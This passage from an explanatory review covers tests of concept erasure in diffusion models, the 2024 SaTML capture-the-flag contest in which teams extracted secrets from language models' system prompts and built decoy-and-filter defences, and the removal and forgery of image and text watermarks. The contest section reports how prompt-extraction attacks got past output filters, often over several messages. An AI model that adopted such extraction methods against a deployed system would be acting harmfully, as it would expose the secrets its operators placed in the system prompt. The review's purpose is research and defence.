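All seven erasure methods look successful with the ordinary prompt. Under optimised inputs, the erased concept reappeared in 71.2% of images for UCE and 0.6% for gradient ascent. UCE left unrelated concepts almost intact: the classifier recognised them in 75.0% of images, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model. Gradient ascent reduced that rate to 52.2%, about a third below the unedited model's.

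More robust methods mostly have larger side effects, but the size of the trade-off varies. The erased concept returned less than half as often with ESD-u as with ESD-x, while accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 0.9 percentage points lower. The task vector was as robust as STEREO against optimised inputs, and its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 7.6 points higher. Lu and colleagues tested each method at a single strength, which for gradient ascent they chose to limit the damage. A different strength would change a method's balance between robustness and side effects, and might change the ranking.

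### Passing one test and failing another

STEREO has the best scores in the table for the ordinary prompt and for added randomness. The erased concept appeared in 3.2% of images when STEREO finished a picture that the original model had barely begun, and in 21.2% when the picture was somewhat more advanced. With RECE, the concept appeared in 58.2% of images under the first kind of optimised input but in 7.2% under the second, close to gradient ascent's 6.5%, so a test using only the second kind would have made RECE look like one of the safer methods.

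The task vector failed in a different way. Few optimised inputs could bring Van Gogh back, but when Lu and colleagues gave the edited model *The Starry Night* with its centre missing, it filled the gap with a recognisable continuation. The classifier's scores for this task, called inpainting, covered the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied, so every method scored between 61.7% and 69.1%. A better guide is the similarity between the filled-in region and the concept's name, measured with the vision-language model CLIP. The unedited model scored 29.5 and the task vector 25.9, close to ESD-x at 26.8 and UCE at 26.9. STEREO had the lowest score, 22.7. ESD-u, which appeared to be an avoiding method in other tests, scored 23.9, below gradient ascent at 24.8, so the results do not fit a clean division into two types.

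Optimised inputs were the most effective way overall to expose remaining knowledge. But in some models from which the team had erased "church", both searches failed and the randomness test recovered the concept.

The pictures a model draws in place of the erased concept are a further clue. With gradient ascent and the task vector, the model tended to settle on one replacement, and its pictures moved steadily away from the original concept as the erasure grew stronger. With the two versions of ESD, the pictures changed more abruptly and then became a variety of unrelated images. In an earlier workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, the same team, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, called the fixed replacements "memory sinks" and found that they already existed in the original model. This fits the theory, because if the prompt still points towards golf balls but golf balls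 have become improbable, the model should produce the nearest thing that is still probable. Lu and colleagues accept that the clue can mislead, because an avoiding method may also happen to pick a consistent substitute.

The preprint's abstract highlights the tension between side effects and robustness, while the final abstract stresses the value of looking beyond adversarial text. After generating more than 100,000 images, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid a concept without destroying it. The evidence is strongest for UCE and ESD, whose erased concepts returned with the original prompt and no search. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) instead made small adjustments to the erased model's weights, and also concluded that UCE and ESD suppress concepts without removing them.

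All these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and thirteen concepts that are easy to picture. Abstract ideas and relationships between objects may behave differently. It is also not always clear what a perfect method would do. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh from a model should also erase Edvard Munch, whose style is related. An artist's lawyer and an art teacher might give different answers, and current methods could not do either precisely.

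### Later work on the trade-off

Other groups have confirmed that erasing one concept can affect others. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 100 concepts and reports that erasure can suppress or distort concepts entangled with the target. Developers can easily miss this damage if they check only a few control concepts that are distant from the target. The task-vector paper, for instance, used six, including a garbage truck and the style of Picasso.

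Researchers disagree about how to handle the conflict between robust erasure and image quality. *CGCE* (2025) describes the same conflict and avoids it by leaving the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier examines the numerical form of each prompt and alters only those that contain an unwanted concept. The method deliberately relies on what Lu and colleagues call avoidance. It could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it gives little protection once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave out the classifier.

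In *SDErasure*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Miao, Fang and colleagues still edit the model. They attribute the damage to treating every concept alike and propose adapting the erasure to each one. This is consistent with Pham and colleagues' 2024 finding that the best layers to edit for Van Gogh were not the best for a French horn. If Miao and colleagues are right, part of the trade-off comes from crude methods and will shrink as those methods improve. Some of it will probably remain, since a painter's style shares brushwork and colours with other styles that the developer wants to keep.

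### Keeping a secret in a language model

Cohen's other red-teaming work concerned text. He and Lemberg entered the contest at the 2024 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML) as team Hestia. The organisers placed each secret, a short string, in a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before customers use it. Teams could add instructions and two output filters, an ordinary program and a language model. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024), which Cohen and Lemberg co-wrote with the organisers and other winners, describes the outcome.

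The organisers first checked that each defence still let the model do ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses every request never leaks anything. Of 72 defences, 44 passed. The column for unrelated concepts in the erasure experiments similarly shows whether a safeguard seems effective only because it makes the model useless.

Hestia's defence put decoy secrets among the instructions and used the program filter to remove the real secret from any answer. The team gave the language-model filter only the small task of restoring normal capitalization, because it made unwanted changes when given more complicated instructions. Hestia's two entries took the first two places in defence, and opponents broke them only three times in total, according to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024). Five teams broke the runner-up's best entry. In attack, Hestia broke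 all 42 defences that were not its own. The winning team also broke 42 but needed fewer interactions, and another team took second place with 41 after a last-day effort.

Every defence in the competition failed at least once. Only 4% of the 137,063 recorded conversations extracted a secret, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that developers should test defences against attackers who adapt to the particular defence. They also recommended testing whole conversations, since about 15% of the successful ones contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the failures. Finally, they advised developers to expect attackers to get around filters. Filtering failed in the competition even though the defenders knew exactly which few characters to protect, and a company that wants to block misinformation, or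 to keep one client's data from another, has a much vaguer target. The contest used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are long out of date, so its success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the argument about filters depends less on the model.

On 15 December 2024 Cohen and seven other researchers, including Valeriia Cherepanova, Bo Li and James Zou, held the Red Teaming GenAI workshop at the NeurIPS conference. According to NeurIPS, its central question was how to identify risks in new systems before they cause harm. The workshop put special emphasis on quantitative evaluation. The contributed talks included one on how language-model defences fail against people who attack over several messages, and another on a mostly unsuccessful search for image attacks that transfer from one vision-language model to another.

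## Watermarking generated images and text, 2024–2026

A watermark can fail through removal, when someone strips the mark from an image so that the owner's detector no longer recognises it, or through forgery, when someone adds the mark to an image that the owner's model never produced. Arabi, Witter and colleagues (2025) explain in *SEAL* that a mark that is harder to remove is also easier to attach to unrelated images. People routinely compress, crop and brighten pictures, so a useful detector must accept damaged copies of the mark. But a forger's rough imitation can look much like a damaged copy, so a detector that tolerates more damage will also accept more imitations.

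With colleagues at NYU, Cohen developed two image watermarks and a component for watermarking text. A 2025 paper he wrote with Anubhav Jain and others demonstrated weaknesses in watermarks based on the initial noise.

### WIND: the noise as the mark

Some earlier watermarks for diffusion models add a pattern to the initial noise. Tree-Ring, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds rings that the owner can detect by inverting the image. The pattern survives many edits, but it slightly changes the distribution of generated images, and attackers can exploit the difference. *Hidden in the Noise*, an ICLR 2025 paper by Arabi and colleagues, uses the random noise itself as the watermark, so the owner doesn't need to add a pattern. This makes the watermark distortion-free, meaning that it leaves the distribution of generated images unchanged.

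Their method, WIND, numbers N possible noises. For each new image, the owner's program picks one of these numbers at random and feeds it, along with a secret string, into a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable but repeatable output. That output determines the noise. The owner has to store only the secret. An attacker who discovers one noise cannot work out the others from it, but may still be able to reuse that one.

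To check an image, the owner inverts it and compares the recovered noise with the known ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrays that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the experiments, the recovered noise had an average similarity of 0.89 to the true noise. Comparing an image with every known noise is slow, so WIND divides the noises into M groups and adds a pattern to each noise that identifies its group. The detector first finds the group, then searches only the roughly N/M noises in it.

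Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 1,000 noises, numbered from 0 to 999, in 20 groups. A noise's group is the remainder when its number is divided by 20, so noise 347 belongs to group 7, along with noises 7, 27, 47 and so on up to 987. The detector compares the image with 20 group patterns and then with the 50 noises in group 7, which takes 70 comparisons instead of 1,000.

The experiments used 100,000 noises, divided into 2,048 groups of about 49 each. The group pattern was the fragile part. After cropping and rescaling, the two-stage search identified the right noise in only 6% of images, because it often picked the wrong group. Searching all 100,000 noises whenever the group search failed raised this to 93%. The full search identified 96.9% correctly on average across untouched images and six kinds of alteration, compared with 81.9% for RingID, a successor to Tree-Ring. The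 group pattern is also the only part of WIND that affects image quality, so omitting it makes the watermark distortion-free but the search slower.

WIND's similarity scores show a remaining tension between resisting removal and resisting forgery. Arabi and colleagues tried to remove the mark by repeatedly regenerating marked images with a diffusion model. After fifty rounds, the average similarity had fallen to 0.12, though the closest of 10,000 candidate noises was still always the right one. When they simulated a forger who had only a similar public model, the forged images averaged 0.17. Any threshold low enough to accept the regenerated images would therefore also accept many forgeries. The threshold of 0.5 that Arabi and colleagues discuss keeps the forgeries out, but it would also reject most of the regenerated images.

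WIND has another weakness that no threshold can fix. Someone can edit something offensive into a genuine marked image, and the result will still pass as the model's output. Arabi and colleagues suggested that owners keep a record of past prompts and noises so that they could look up what the model originally generated. Such a record grows with every image and needs protecting, and it may do little to help an owner prove an image's origin to a third party.

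### SEAL: tying the mark to the content

SEAL, which the group presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, does without a record by making the noise depend on what the image shows. If someone transfers the noise to a picture of something else, the noise and the content no longer agree. To generate a marked image, the owner's program

1. generates a trial image from the user's prompt and ordinary random noise;
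2. has a captioning model describe the trial image in words;
3. computes the embedding of the caption;
4. converts the embedding into 1,024 small patches of noise, using a secret string;
5. generates the final image from the same prompt and the new noise.

The trial image is necessary because the detector will have only the finished picture, not the prompt, and a prompt often leaves much of the picture unspecified. To check an image, the program captions it and computes the noise that the caption implies. It also inverts the image to recover the noise that the model actually used. If the two noise patterns match in enough patches, the program labels the image as watermarked.

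Captions of similar pictures rarely have identical embeddings, so the conversion in step 4 must tolerate small differences. SEAL therefore first applies SimHash, which Moses Charikar published in 2002, because an ordinary hash function produces an unrelated output after even the slightest change in its input. For each patch, SimHash draws b random directions and records whether the embedding points along or against each one. These b yes-or-no results, together with the patch's number and the secret, determine the patch's noise.

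If the angle between two embeddings is θ, a random direction gives them different answers with probability θ/180°. All b answers must agree for a patch to match, which happens with probability

(1 − θ/180°)<sup>b</sup>.

Arabi and colleagues use b = 7. At 45° the probability is 0.75<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.133, so about 137 of the 1,024 patches should match. At 65° the expected number is 44. In their worked example they treat embeddings up to about 55° apart as related, which gives a threshold of 79 matches. An image at 45° passes almost every time. According to the formula, one at 60° passes about 0.9% of the time and one at 65° about once in a million. The paper's table gives higher figures, 5.3% and 0.09%, which do not follow from the formula. Counting matches across all the patches gives a sharp boundary even though each patch is unreliable evidence on its own.

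The calculation assumes that inversion recovers every patch well enough to recognise it. The experiments used a threshold of only 12 matches, presumably because inversion fails to recover many patches that should match. By the formula alone, 12 matches would correspond to an angle of about 85°, and even embeddings at right angles would produce 8 matches. In practice, the boundary is therefore probably less sharp than in the example.

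Arabi and colleagues tested SEAL by pasting an object, such as a cat, into marked images. Counting matches barely detected the change, with a ROC-AUC of 0.551. This is surprising, because in a separate measurement a pasted cat turned the caption's embedding by 71° on average, well beyond the 55° boundary. A second check, the spatial test, raised the ROC-AUC to 0.982 and did nearly as well on objects that covered only a tenth of the image. Seven answers per patch allow only 128 possible noises, so the owner can try them all. Patches that match none of them have probably been altered, and if they are clustered, someone has probably edited that part of the picture.

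The SEAL paper also considers a forger with a full copy of the owner's model, who can recover the noise accurately and use it for a different picture. SEAL scored 0.708 in this test, which is far from secure. But WIND, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, another noise-based method, all scored 0 because they check the noise but not whether it suits the picture.

In exchange, SEAL is easier to remove than some rivals, as Arabi and colleagues acknowledge. Its average score was 0.896 under ordinary changes such as rotation, compression and blurring. They argue that a persistent attacker can remove most existing watermarks anyway, and that protection from forgery makes companies more willing to use watermarks. That argument is reasonable for a company worried about its reputation, but weaker for a newspaper that wants to know whether a photograph is synthetic, since its editors could conclude little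 from a missing mark.

### SimKey: the same idea for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random among likely continuations. Many text watermarks replace this randomness with numbers that a secret key determines. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit those numbers too well to be a coincidence. Developers often derive a fresh key for each token from the last few tokens. If an editor changes one word, the detector derives the wrong keys for the next few words.

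*SimKey* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), a method Cohen co-developed, replaces this step. It computes an embedding of the preceding text and applies SimHash to it, so a paraphrase will often produce the same key. With the paper's hash of four yes-or-no answers, embeddings 30° apart share a key 48% of the time and embeddings at right angles 6% of the time. SimKey only supplies keys, so developers can combine it with various existing ways of marking the tokens.

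The table shows the percentage of watermarked text the detector recognised after three kinds of alteration, when it wrongly flagged at most about 1% of unmarked text. In each pair of figures, the first is for ordinary keys and the second for SimKey.

| Marking method | 15 tokens replaced by plausible alternatives | Translated into French and back | 15 tokens replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
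| ExpMin | 2.5 → 45.0 | 11.3 → 50.0 | 6.3 → 7.5 |
| SynthID | 50.0 → 87.5 | 62.5 → 68.8 | 81.3 → 70.0 |
| WaterMax | 2.5 → 61.3 | 1.3 → 30.0 | 7.5 → 25.0 |

SimKey clearly helps when a text's meaning stays roughly the same, though it improved detection after translation only slightly with SynthID, a Google DeepMind method. The evidence on forgery is weaker. Kodama and colleagues want the mark to disappear when someone inserts unrelated material, but SynthID with SimKey still detected 70% of texts after 15 random token replacements, and WaterMax detected more of them with SimKey than without it. Random tokens are also a poor test of forgery, because a real forger would add a coherent, damaging sentence.

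Kodama and colleagues also point out that the mark still consists of particular tokens, even though the key depends on meaning. Replacing a marked word with a synonym destroys the evidence in that word even if the detector recovers the right key. Names and punctuation often survive translation, which helps in longer texts. Making the choice of tokens also depend on meaning would probably help more, but it could sacrifice the distortion-free property.

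### Responses in 2026

In February 2026, Gao, Yang and colleagues reported in *SLICE* that SEAL can still be defeated. In their own design, a vision-language model writes four short descriptions of an image, covering its subject, setting, action and details. Each description determines the noise in a separate region of the initial array, so a mismatch in one region indicates what has changed. The detector classifies an image as intact, partly altered or lacking a valid mark. In the hardest of three forgery tests, SLICE accepted 19% of the forged images and SEAL accepted 81%.

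One of Gao and colleagues' examples suggests that SLICE's diagnosis is still rough. After an edit turned a girl into a boy with a different pose, the regions for action and details failed, but the region for the subject passed, with 55 matches against a threshold of 35. SLICE also depends on each region staying in its place, and its ROC-AUC fell to 0.054 under heavy cropping and rescaling. Gao and colleagues propose adding forensic tools that detect traces of resizing. These tools can show that someone has altered a picture but cannot restore the evidence of which model made it.

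*SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links the mark to the content in a different way. It does not cite SEAL and seems to have been developed in parallel. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a network to give similar codes to images generated from the same prompt and unrelated codes to other images. The code determines which numbers in the initial noise change sign, and the detector reverses those changes before checking for the mark. If the content is different, the detector flips the wrong numbers and scrambles the mark. An owner can add this step to an existing noise-based watermark without redesigning it. Flipping signs also preserves the distribution of the noise, since positive and negative values are equally likely.

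In one kind of forgery test, which used the owner's model, without SemBind all four watermarks accepted virtually every forgery. SemBind reduced this to at most 10% for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, but a newer version of Gaussian Shading still accepted up to 59%. The owner can adjust the old trade-off by choosing what share of the noise the code affects. A larger share gives more protection from forgery but makes the mark less robust to ordinary edits.

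In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) question SEAL's reliance on captions, which may leave out an image's appearance or composition. For example, "a dog on a beach" describes many different pictures. Yossef et al. instead trained a network to compute embeddings directly from images, keeping an image close to edited copies of itself and far from other images generated from the same prompt.

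Their method also needs no access to the model's internals, whereas WIND and SEAL must set the initial noise and invert the image. The program requests several candidate images for a prompt and uses SimHash to assign each a code. A secret key gives every code a score, and the program tends to release a high-scoring candidate. Every candidate has the same chance of release when averaged over all possible keys, so the method is distortion-free in that sense. The detector needs only the image network and the key. The method works even with a commercial service that returns only finished images. On OpenAI's image service, with eight candidates per image, the ROC-AUC was 0.815 for single images and 0.978 for batches of five.

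Choosing among finished images limits how reliably a single image can be detected. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked images, the chance that at least one of 32 candidates would trigger it is at most 32%, because each candidate is an ordinary image until the program selects it. The program can't release a detectable image if none of the candidates is detectable. The actual detection rate in this setting was 13.5% for one image and 99.7% for a batch of ten. The method therefore suits an account that posts many pictures better than a single disputed photograph. Generating 32 images to release one also takes a lot of computation.

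Yossef and colleagues also ran new tests of SEAL. At a setting meant to flag 20% of unmarked images, it detected the mark in every unedited image and in 97.9% of images after compression or changes in appearance. Detection fell to 14.5% after cropping or shifting and to 10.0% after changes by an image-editing model. Both figures are below the rate at which SEAL flagged unmarked images, so the mark was effectively undetectable. SEAL also reduced the variety of images generated from the same prompt by 13.2%. This fits a limitation that Arabi and colleagues had acknowledged. SEAL is distortion-free for a single image, but similar content leads to similar noise, so a set of related images can reveal a pattern.

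SEAL's low figure for edited images partly reflects a difference in what the two groups want from a watermark. One of the edits in the 2026 tests added a small cat to the background, and Yossef and colleagues wanted the watermark to survive it. The best of their three configurations recognised 80% of the 20 edited images, while SEAL recognised 10%. In SEAL's own pasted-object test, however, an attack counted as successful if the image still passed as watermarked after someone had added a cat.
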